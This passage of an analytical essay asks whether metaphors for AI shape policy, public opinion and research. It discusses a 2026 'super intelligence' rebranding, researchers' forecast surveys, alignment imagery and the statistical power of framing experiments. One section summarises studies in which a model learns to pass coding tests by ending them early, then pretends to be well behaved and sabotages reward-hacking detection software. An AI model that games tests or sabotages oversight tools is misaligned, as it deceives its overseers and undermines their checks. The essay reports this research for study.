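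The term "super intelligence" spread quickly among people who answer to the president or deal with him. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology executives signed a separate "SI accord" on the day of the order. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that in October the department told its staff to use the term in emails, speeches, websites and job titles.

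By early December, federal officials were mostly complying, but Giella found both terms on several agencies' websites. Half of the 12 projects in one Department of Energy announcement still had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said Congress would use the new term only for the most advanced language models.

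The timing suggests that Trump's policy led to the new name, not the reverse. Walker writes that Trump had already dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax and called for a new "AI Force". Trump had also polled his followers on social media about a new name for AI, at a time of protests against data centres and worries about jobs. "Superior intelligence" won at least one of the polls. His advisers were warning that public distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterm elections. Public opinion therefore seems to have been a reason for the new name, which makes it harder to tell whether the name later changed public opinion.

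People who use the word "superintelligence" also disagree about policy, so the label doesn't determine which policy they support. Trump says "super intelligence" and wants to encourage the technology, while Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, yet they share some of Trump's opposition to restrictions.

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, contends that the terms people use for AI "derail legal and policy frameworks". Sinha traces the problem to 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence" for a funding proposal, largely to set his project apart from the rival field of cybernetics. Much of Sinha's argument is that such terms misdescribe the technology. That may be true, but a misleading term could still have no effect on the law.

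So far, the changes that can be traced to the new label are mostly in names, such as that of the government's Super Intelligence Task Force. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now. That could change, because Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. A definition that covered only systems more capable than humans could exempt ordinary software from some rules. This would change policy, but because of the definition's scope rather than the word it defined.

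A shift in the polls since September would not be enough to show that the label changed public opinion, because people also heard about the attack on Hugging Face and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in those months. If a pollster switched from "AI" to "super intelligence" between two surveys, people might also be reacting to the new wording of the question. Asking a random half of the participants about each term in the same week would isolate the immediate effect of the wording, as in the experiments on public opinion, but not the effect of hearing the term from the government for months.

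Californians are a weak comparison group, even though their state agencies have kept the old term under Newsom's order. They still hear the president use the new one, and they differed from other Americans in politics and in ties to the AI industry long before the order.

### Dates, drafts and experiments

Dates are most useful for ruling out a metaphor's influence, since a metaphor can't have affected a decision that officials made before they heard it. They are much weaker evidence that a popular metaphor led to a later law, because a scandal or an election may have produced both.

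The ACLU and Brown University's CNTR (2026) used computational methods to study 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, whose drafters often borrow and refine language from other bills. Researchers could use similar methods to trace a term such as "frontier model" from the first bill that used it to later ones. But legislators may copy a definition to save time, so its spread would not show that the term had persuaded anyone.

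A more revealing case would be a bill whose sponsors and supporters stayed the same while its central description of AI changed. If the sponsors replaced "product" with "agent" and then rewrote the section on liability, the new description might have led to the new rule. But they might equally have wanted the rule first and changed the description to suit it, so researchers would also need the sponsors' emails or interviews with them.

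Metaphors probably appear more often in debates than in bills, which consist largely of definitions and duties. *How new issues become polarized* combines a survey of 129 state legislators with case studies of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Debates show which arguments politicians will make in public, but a politician who calls AI an arms race during a debate may have decided weeks earlier how to vote.

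Official language can also be a poor guide to policy. Schiff, in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, found that broad statements about ethics in American AI policy often failed to become specific proposals. He suggests that some ethical policies were technically difficult or unacceptable to the people whose agreement they needed, and that agencies had limited powers. Counting only the mentions of ethics would overestimate its influence, and counting mentions of a popular metaphor could do the same.

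Only an experiment can deal with all of these problems at once, and it can measure more than clicks. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators in a southern state. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and chose four at random for each legislator, so he could examine how the information changed their positions. A researcher could test a metaphor by writing two versions of each briefing, with and without it.

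The number of legislators limits how small an effect such a study could detect. Zelizer's design provides about 300 briefings, or 150 for each version, which would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.3 if the answers were independent. Even if all 7,300 state legislators took part and revealed their positions, the smallest effect detectable with the same reliability would be about 0.07, larger than the 0.04 average for word-level frames in politics. About 650 legislators would be enough to detect 0.22, the average for concept-level frames, but the two briefings would then probably differ in content as well.

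## Do metaphors shape what AI researchers think and study?

AI researchers know far more about AI than most legislators do, so the way someone describes it might affect them less. The most direct evidence comes from surveys of researchers about when machines will outperform people. The research group AI Impacts put two versions of this question to people who had published at leading AI conferences. The first was about when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second was about when they could do the same for every occupation. In both versions, AI Impacts told participants to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

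Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the year in which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

It is strange that the date for occupations is later than the date for tasks, since machines that can do every task people do at work can presumably do every job. The gap also appears in the individual answers from 2023, so it isn't due to how the researchers combined them. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that when the survey asked for the chance of success within 20 years, the median answer was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

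### Is the gap an effect of wording?

The two questions differed in more than one word. Before the occupation question, participants estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may well make someone more cautious. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

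In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues add that respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have assumed that employers would have to adopt the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) misreads the question in the second way, describing the occupation forecast as requiring economic deployment although the question told respondents to ignore it.

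Answer format gives a cleaner comparison, because the event and its definition were the same in both versions. Half the participants estimated the chance of success by a given year, and the other half estimated the year by which success would have a given chance. For the task question in 2023, the 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 in the second. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023.

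People who report such surveys also choose which question's results to cite. Adamczewski found that the date for tasks had been cited far more widely than the date for occupations. When he combined the two questions and used medians, the estimated probability reached 50% in 2073.

These effects are large, but none of them comes from a metaphor. They may also be better evidence about forecasting than about AI expertise. In 2023, the same researchers thought it would take 27 years before AI had an even chance of solving a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on that list, three years later. Knowing how to train a neural network evidently doesn't help people much in predicting the year, so the question can easily influence their answer.

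AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, according to its *FAQ* on the method, but does not seem to have published the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of a smaller panel. Its experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, which the institute defined in terms of non-physical occupations. This figure isn't comparable with those in the table above because both the question and the respondents were different.

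An earlier dispute concerned how to read this panel's answers. The institute had asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, then presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that these are different quantities. For example, someone who is certain that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid progress" is also certain that most won't.

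It is not yet known whether expertise weakens the effect of a metaphor for AI. Hou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both recruited people without a background in computing, so their experiments don't test this. Knowledge of other subjects sometimes protects people from framing. It protected basketball fans judging free throws, for example, but not physicians choosing treatments.

### Do researchers mislead themselves with names?

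Some AI researchers have long complained that people in their field fool themselves with the names they give their programs. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called such names wishful mnemonics. His examples included "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL" as names for parts of programs.

In ordinary programming, it helps to name a part after its purpose. A programmer who calls a routine "SORT" knows what sorting is and how to do it, and can easily check that the routine works. But nobody in 1976 knew how to write a program that understood English, so a researcher who called the main loop "UNDERSTAND" was assuming what the program was supposed to show. McDermott thought the researcher was the person most likely to be misled. He recommended calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that it performs some part of understanding,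 or using a name that describes what the program does, such as "NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER".

McDermott also criticized Conniver, a programming language he had helped create. It used the word "contexts" for multiple databases, which made understanding a sentence in context sound easy. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later revived his phrase for one of the fallacies she sees in current thinking about AI, according to the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023).

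His test is still useful, but many modern systems can pass it. If we renamed a "reasoning" model G0034, its proofs would still be valid. Names are more likely to mislead when there is no agreed way to check whether they apply, as with "wants" or "understands".

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner applies McDermott's argument to his own field in *danger of suggestive terminology*. His list of suspect terms includes "agent", "shoggoth", "hallucination" and even "learning", but "reward" is the most important. In reinforcement learning, a program gives a model's attempts scores, called rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that it repeats the behaviour that scored well. Nothing in this procedure requires the model to want a high score or even to represent one, although the word "reward" suggests something the model wants. Turner thinks AI systems probably won't try to maximise reward.

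We can test whether an argument depends on the connotations of "reward" by replacing the word with a literal description. For example, someone might claim that a model wants reward and will therefore seize control of the computer that issues it. Put literally, the claim is that an algorithm used a score to adjust the model, so the model will seize control of the computer that calculates the score. This conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, that training has made the model pursue the score, which the word "reward" had implied without any argument.

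The missing premise could still be true. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that did seek success or reward when it could get it fairly easily. A reader commented on *Dreams of AI alignment*, the forum version of Turner's post, that the argument for accidents with advanced AI might be wrong in many ways but doesn't depend on word games. If someone can restate an argument in neutral terms and defend each step, the original wording did no harm.

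Turner gives a better example of harm when he complains about amateur theorising. He says people debate whether training will favour "schemers", "saints" or "sycophants" by asking which is simplest, sometimes without knowing the research on what neural networks tend to learn. The names make three vague possibilities feel like definite kinds of machine that can be compared for simplicity. But Turner doesn't show that these people would have read the research if the names had been less vivid. He also accepts that some of the terms are useful, and recommends replacing them at least in private thought.

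Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the field's name has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, or match photographs of faces. Calling them all AI, she argues, suggests that a single thing can do all these jobs, which creates the illusion of a machine that learns as flexibly as a person.

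In Bender's view, this affects research as well as public opinion. Researchers who want a general learning algorithm need a way to measure generality, and have accepted very large datasets or collections of varied language tests as substitutes for one. This has led to unsupported claims that systems have "visual understanding" or "natural language understanding", much as McDermott feared.

Bender's claim that these systems are all separate and built for one purpose is now hard to maintain for language models, since one model can translate a contract, write software and help to prove a theorem. Her history also suggests a limit to what the name can do. During the periods known as AI winters, when funders lost interest in AI, work on tasks such as translation and image processing continued, often without the label. The name may therefore have affected who got money more than what researchers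 worked on. (As Bender points out, "winter" is itself a metaphor, and it takes the side of the people who lost their funding.)

### Which images lie behind alignment research?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Several lines of their work have a picture of AI attached to them, and each picture makes some questions seem more natural than others:

| Image of AI | Question it raises | A natural experiment |
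|---|---|---|
| An opponent at chess | Did we give it the right objective? | Give a system an imperfect objective and see how it exploits the flaw |
| A product of evolution | Did it acquire goals that nobody chose? | Change the circumstances after training and see what it pursues |
| A simulator of characters | Which character is it producing now? | Vary the prompt and see when the character changes |
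| A persona | Which character has training selected? | Alter the training and see how the character changes |

In a 2019 interview quoted in Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compared giving a more intelligent machine the wrong objective to setting up a chess match that humanity would lose. The institute considers this typical of the 2010s, when people usually imagined advanced AI as an optimizer pursuing its own goals. The comparison is useful because it separates competence from good intentions. But a chess player gains only when the opponent loses, while a machine with a slightly wrong objective might serve us well most of the time.

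The evolution metaphor suggests a different problem, the unintended goals that Yudkowsky and Soares warn about. Turner's list includes three names researchers gave such goals: "inner goal", "mesa objective" and "optimization daemon".

The comparison with evolution is a good reason to look for unintended goals in trained networks, but it can't show how common they are. Evolution shaped brains indirectly, through genes, and each brain then learned over a lifetime. Training adjusts the network directly, and developers can inspect the result, change the examples and start again. These differences might make unintended goals rarer, or might only make them easier to find.

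People who see a model as a simulator think of it as something like a novelist, who can write a murderer without being one. They would ask which character is speaking before asking what the model wants. The persona view seems to have influenced which experiments researchers run. For example, Lu and colleagues measured how far other roles were from the Assistant, which would make little sense if they thought of the model as a chess opponent.

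However, a change in the technology may explain both the new metaphor and the new experiments, without either having caused the other. The best-known AI systems of the 2010s included programs that won games, and chatbots that talk like people became famous after 2022. Researchers could have adopted the new metaphor and turned from studying objectives to studying characters in response to that change.

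The same problem arises with methods from the human sciences. Lewis-Kraus, in *What Is Claude?*, describes researchers at Anthropic who examine a model's neurons, give it psychology experiments and put it on a therapist's couch. He also calls a language model a monumental pile of small numbers. Someone who thought of a model only as numbers might never try a psychology experiment. But a researcher could try one because the model answers questions in English, and keep running them if the results are useful.

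Researchers can also examine a metaphor directly. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, draws on his earlier essay about how human-like an AI's motivations need to be for it to be safe. The alien metaphor implies that the system is unlike us, while the persona metaphor implies that it is like us. Asking how much the likeness matters helps researchers avoid accepting either assumption without examining it.

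### What does Edmund have to do with cheating at code?

Anthropic's *From shortcuts to sabotage* (November 2025) opens by comparing AI models to Edmund, the villain of Shakespeare's *King Lear*. People call Edmund base because he is illegitimate. He forges letters, frames his brother and eventually orders the deaths of innocent people. On Anthropic's reading, he decides that if society considers him base, he may as well be base.

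The corresponding AI model is one that cheats during training. A model that has to write a program that passes a set of tests can sometimes skip the work and end the tests early in a way that the scoring software records as a pass. This is called reward hacking. The comparison with Edmund suggests that a model that learns to cheat may take on the character of a cheat and start to misbehave in ways unrelated to programming. If this misbehavior comes from what cheating implies about the model, then telling the model that cheating is acceptable should prevent it.

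MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested both ideas in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model already trained on a large amount of text some ways to cheat, using either specially written documents or instructions. They then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used for its real models and that allowed this kind of cheating.

The model learned to cheat and also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be better behaved than it was. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the software 12% of the time. In another version, a line in the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated at almost every opportunity, but the other bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

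This result shows that what a model learns from an act can depend on whether the act was allowed. It doesn't show that models have anything like Edmund's resentment. The same results would follow if a model that cheats without permission learns to disregard what people want, while one that cheats with permission learns to follow instructions. This explanation is simpler and doesn't involve character.

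The story also differs crucially from the experiment, because Edmund's society calls him base before he has done anything wrong, whereas nobody called the model a cheat before it cheated. The 2026 study cited by Marks and colleagues is a closer parallel. In that study, a model trained on more descriptions of badly behaved AI became a worse-behaved assistant. Edmund also has an ordinary motive, since he wants his brother's land. As he is dying, he tries to save Cordelia, whose death he has ordered, so someone could also have cited him if the model had suddenly reformed late in training.

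Other researchers' results are mixed. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom looked for the effect outside Anthropic's training system and found some of it. The model in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* learned to cheat in particular situations and sometimes found new tricks, but did not become more broadly malicious.

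One possible reason is that the documents in Anthropic's experiment taught the model what cheating means as well as how to do it. A model that discovers a trick by trial and error might not connect it with villainy. This would fit the comparison with Edmund, but it is an explanation after the fact. Testing it would require giving models documents that present the same tricks as either shameful or routine.

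Edmund probably didn't inspire the experiment either. Earlier research on insecure code had already pointed to both the problem and the remedy, so anyone who knew those results could have designed the Anthropic experiment without having read *King Lear*. The abstract of MacDiarmid and colleagues' paper doesn't mention Edmund, though the version for a wider audience opens with him. This evidence suggests that he only illustrates the finding. The broader idea that a model takes on a character may have influenced the work more.

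### How could an image be shown to direct research?

The most useful records would be proposals and messages written before an experiment. If a researcher's notes compared a model to Edmund, derived a prediction that rival views did not make, and only then described the experiment, the comparison probably contributed something to the research. It contributed nothing if it first appeared in a draft of the press release. The notes would also have to include failed predictions, because people who remember only a metaphor's successes will overestimate how much it helped, and a metaphor that fits every result can't have helped anyone decide what to study.

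As another check, based on McDermott's advice, a researcher could rewrite a proposal without the metaphor and ask colleagues whether the experiment still seemed worth doing. If it did, the metaphor may have been only a label, although it could still have given the researcher the idea early on without leaving a trace in the argument.

An experiment could test whether metaphors influence what researchers choose to study. All the participants would read the same account of a model that cheats on programming tests. One third of them would also read a comparison to Edmund in *King Lear*, another third would read a comparison to a student who has learned to pass exams without studying, and the rest would read no comparison. Each researcher would then propose the next study. Judges who didn't know which version each researcher had read would count how many wanted to investigate the model's character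 and how many wanted to repair the tests.

Recruiting enough people would be difficult but possible. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, paid those who took part and received 2,778 responses. An experiment that divided the same number of people into three groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about d = 0.13 between any two groups. That is slightly larger than the average effect of metaphorical frames in political experiments. A smaller effect could still matter if it changed what one influential laboratory studied, but a survey of individual researchers would be unlikely to find it.

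## How can one tell whether a framing result is reliable?

Most experiments on descriptions of AI have too few participants to detect the small effects that research on political metaphors would lead us to expect. A reader can check for this with one line of arithmetic, and can look for other weaknesses with these questions:

- Did the study have enough participants?
- Did the facts change along with the metaphor?
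- Was there a neutral control?
- Could participants guess what the researchers hoped to find?
- How many outcomes and subgroups did the researchers examine?
- Who took part?
- Did participants understand the answer options as the researchers did?
- How long after the reading did the researchers measure opinion, and how many times had people read the message?

### How many participants are enough?

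Suppose that two groups of n people read different texts. Even if the wording has no effect, their average answers will differ by chance, typically by about √(2/n) standard deviations. This quantity is the standard error. A difference passes the usual 5% threshold if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of passing, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

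$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Detecting the average effect of word-level frames in politics (d = 0.04) takes about 9,800 people in each group. Detecting the average effect takes about 1,300 per group for all metaphorical frames (d = 0.11) and about 325 for concept-level frames (d = 0.22).

The same formula gives the smallest effect that a finished study had an 80% chance of detecting from final answers alone:

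| Comparison | People per group | Smallest d |
|---|---|---|
| Steen and colleagues, largest experiment, any two openings | about 340 | 0.21 |
| Hou and colleagues, human-like v plain wording | 366 and 352 | 0.21 |
| Dorsch and Deroy, "trustworthy" v "reliable" | about 240 | 0.26 |
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment, any two videos | about 117 | 0.37 |
| Petersen and Almor, agent v instrument wording | about 60 | 0.51 |

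None of these studies could reliably detect an effect of 0.11, let alone 0.04. Steen and colleagues planned their largest experiment to detect a "small" effect, by which they meant a d of about 0.2, five times the average for word-level frames.

Chen and colleagues planned their first experiment to detect a d of 0.5, so it could easily have missed a d of 0.2. The tool and machine videos may therefore have had a small effect that the experiment didn't detect. The low power is no reason to doubt the effect they found for the companion video on the same ratings. Having each participant rate 40 capacities made each person's score more precise but didn't increase the number of participants.

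Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. If the true effect is 0.11 and each group has 100 people, the study has only a 12% chance of a significant result. To be significant, the observed effect must be at least 0.28, two and a half times the true effect.

### What does the null result on human-like wording exclude?

Hou and colleagues did better than the table suggests, because they also asked for people's opinions before the reading. Much of the variation in final answers comes from opinions people already held, and researchers can use the first answers to remove some of it. If r is the correlation between a person's first and second answers, adjusting for the first answer multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r², which is a reduction of about half at r = 0.7. Hou and colleagues instead subtracted the first answer from the second, which multiplies the required sample size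 by 2(1 − r), a 40% reduction at r = 0.7. If r is below 0.5, subtracting makes the estimate less precise than ignoring the first answer.

Their data also show that final answers alone can be misleading. Among people who read about language models, those given the human-like wording ended up 0.36 points more positive about AI's effect on society, on a five-point scale, than those given the plain wording. But the gap was the same before anyone had read anything, and opinion then rose by 0.13 points in both groups. If the researchers had asked only at the end, they might have concluded that human-like wording makes people more positive about AI.

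For the two technologies combined, the published averages and p-values imply that human-like wording raised opinion on this question by about 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.11). If the standard deviation of the answers was about one point, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect on this question was about 0.13 points, compared with 0.21 using final answers alone. Detecting an effect of 0.13 points with final answers alone would have taken about 2.7 times as many people. The gain in precision was probably smaller for safety testing and loss of control, because people answered different questions before and after the reading.

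Given this result, an immediate effect as large as 0.22 on opinion of AI's social impact is unlikely. An effect of 0.04 remains possible, and that is the fairest size to expect from an experiment that changed verbs and sentence structure. The result is also weak evidence about the effects of a more vivid comparison, such as an alien mind, or of reading for years that AI "thinks".

### Did anything else change with the metaphor?

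One can check for differences in content by comparing the two texts and noting what a reader could learn from only one of them. The companion video fails this test because its narrator said that models learn to show empathy. Hou and colleagues' texts come much closer to passing, but some of their plain sentences also reveal that people are using the system. Hou and colleagues often changed the verb along with the grammar, so even a clear effect would not have shown which edit mattered. Testing four versions of each text, one for each combination of verb and grammar, would separate the two effects.

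A missing neutral control is fairly easy to spot. Epstein and colleagues, for instance, compared describing AI as an artist only with describing it as a tool. Adding a neutral control may not be enough, because the plain wording may also sound less serious than the metaphor, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky found with "problem". Researchers could use two controls, an ordinary phrase and a literal one that is as alarming as the metaphor. If the metaphor has more effect than the ordinary phrase but no more than the alarming one, the difference is probably due to alarm.

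### Did participants guess the aim, and did the researchers get lucky?

Participants who work out what a study is about may give the answers they think the researchers want. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, people wrote down one thing they had learned from the companion video and then rated whether models have feelings, so many could have guessed what the study was testing.

Hou and colleagues advertised their study as "Views of AI" and asked several of the same questions before and after the reading, so participants probably realised that the researchers were looking for changes of opinion. Some may have repeated their first answers to seem consistent, which would hide a real effect. But each participant saw only one version of the text and had no obvious way to know that its wording was being tested.

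Participants in the crime experiments would have had trouble guessing that the study was about a single word, unless they had taken part before. Thibodeau and Boroditsky discarded 13% and 15% of the responses in their two 2015 experiments because people reported doing a similar study or gave an invalid completion code. Screening out repeat participants this way relies on people remembering earlier studies and admitting to them, so it also helps to ask everyone at the end what they thought the study was about.

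False positives are more likely when researchers measure many outcomes. Hou and colleagues tested the effect of wording on 13 outcomes for each of two technologies, or 26 comparisons. If wording had no effect, we would expect one or two p-values below 0.05, but there were none. The lowest, 0.052, was for whether AI will become as good as human teachers, among people who had read about language models. Had the researchers published only that comparison, it might have looked like a hint of an effect.

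### Who took part, and what did the questions mean to them?

Random assignment makes a comparison fair within a sample, but the effect may differ among people missing from that sample. In Hou and colleagues' sample, 61% of participants were aged 18 to 39 and only 7% were over 60. If a metaphor had an effect of 0.30 on people over 60 and 0.05 on younger people, the average effect would be about 0.07 in such a sample but about 0.13 in a country where 30% of adults are over 60. Nobody knows whether effects differ this much by age, and the 57 participants over 60 are too few to find out.

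Exclusions made after people read the texts can also undo random assignment. Hou and colleagues assigned 200 people to each text about language models, then dropped anyone who did badly on the reading test. This removed 38 people who had read the plain version and 25 who had read the human-like one. Chance could explain that difference, but a larger one would have raised doubts about whether the remaining readers were still comparable.

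The meaning of a question can change too, as it did when people came to see neighbourhood watch as reform rather than enforcement. Questions about AI are especially prone to this. If a survey asked in August 2026 whether the government should restrict superintelligence, respondents may have pictured a machine that outsmarts humanity, but by October, after President Trump had renamed AI, they may have pictured a chatbot. Researchers should have separate raters interpret the answer options at the time of the experiment, before anyone sees the results.

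Opinions about AI can also change quickly. Participants' average rating of models' cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22 in the nine months between Chen and colleagues' two experiments. This didn't distort the estimated effect of the videos, because each experiment had its own comparison groups. Comparing viewers from one year with non-viewers from another would have distorted it.

### How long do framing effects last?

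Chen and colleagues' second experiment used new participants, so it doesn't show how long the effect of the companion video lasts. To measure that, researchers have to question the same people again. *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016), a systematic review of studies that did so, concludes that most found effects that outlasted the first exposure, but that how long they last depends heavily on whether people also encounter competing frames. It found little evidence about how long behavioural or emotional effects last.

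A Dutch experiment tested repetition. Lecheler, Keer and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Repetitive News Framing on Political Opinions over Time*, gave 296 people news articles that argued either for or against spending more on care for the elderly. Some read one article. Others read four different articles over two weeks, all on the same side. The table shows how much more the readers of favourable articles supported the spending than the readers of unfavourable ones, on a seven-point scale:

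| Time since the start | One article | Four articles |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the first article | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Two weeks | 0.13 | 1.12 |
| Six weeks | −0.05 | 0.48 |

The two-week figures aren't a fair comparison, because the people who read four articles had just finished the last one. The six-week figures are more informative: a gap of about half a point remained four weeks after the fourth article, while the effect of a single article had disappeared. But the groups had only 55 to 69 people by then, and the difference between the two gaps is 0.53 points, with a margin of error of about 0.54. This suggests but doesn't establish that repetition makes effects last.

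To claim that two subgroups differ, researchers have to compare the effects with each other instead of checking which ones are statistically significant. Lecheler and colleagues report that only people with moderate political knowledge still showed an effect at six weeks, but the estimated effects were almost identical, at 0.45 points for people with low knowledge, 0.47 for moderate and 0.48 for high. The moderate group's effect was the only significant one because its estimate was the most precise.

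These articles contained arguments, and their initial effect (a d of about 0.4) was ten times the average for word-level frames (0.04). If a metaphor with that average effect faded at the same rate, its effect would shrink to about 0.01 within two weeks. Reading the metaphor four times might instead roughly double the initial effect, to 0.09. No experiment seems to have followed readers of a metaphor for AI in this way.

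### A study that could settle the question

Suppose we want to know whether calling AI a "tool" or an "alien mind" changes support for a policy, such as requiring companies to get a federal licence before training AI models more capable than any now on sale.

A week before the experiment, participants would rate their support for a dozen policies on a seven-point scale, with the licence hidden among questions about housing and transport. This would supply a first measurement without revealing the topic. A computer would then assign them to three groups. Each group would read the same short news report about an AI system that moved a bank's money without approval, with one sentence changed near the start:

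- The system is a tool.
- The system is an alien mind.
- The system is a computer program.

Raters would check beforehand that the third sentence is not unusually reassuring. A fourth group of about 500 people would read arguments for the licence, to confirm that the questions can detect a change of opinion.

Everyone would rate the licence again straight after the report. Over the next two weeks, they would read three more reports about other incidents. In these reports, a random half of each metaphor group would see the metaphor every time, and the other half would see only the plain sentence. All participants would rate the licence after the last report and again six weeks after the start. At the end, the researchers would invite them to send their representative a message about the licence, and would ask whether they think AI literally has a mind. If "alien mind" influenced only people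 who believe AI has a mind, the sentence may have worked as a factual claim rather than a metaphor.

The main outcome would be support for the licence after the first report. There are three pairs of groups to compare, so the significance threshold should fall from 5% to about 1.7%. Detecting an effect of 0.04 would then take about 13,100 people in each group, or 6,700 if the first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.7. The whole study would need about 20,600 people. Paying each of them for 45 minutes at Chen and colleagues' rate of $15 an hour would cost about $230,000. Recruiting a representative sample would cost more. The later comparisons would include fewer people who had seen the metaphor every time, but could still detect an effect of about 0.05 even if a fifth of the participants dropped out.

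With groups this large, finding no effect would also be informative. The margin of error on each comparison would be about 0.03, or just over one percentage point of support when opinion is evenly split. If all three differences were close to zero, anyone who still thought the choice between these words affects support for the licence would have to argue that the effect takes more than four news reports to appear.
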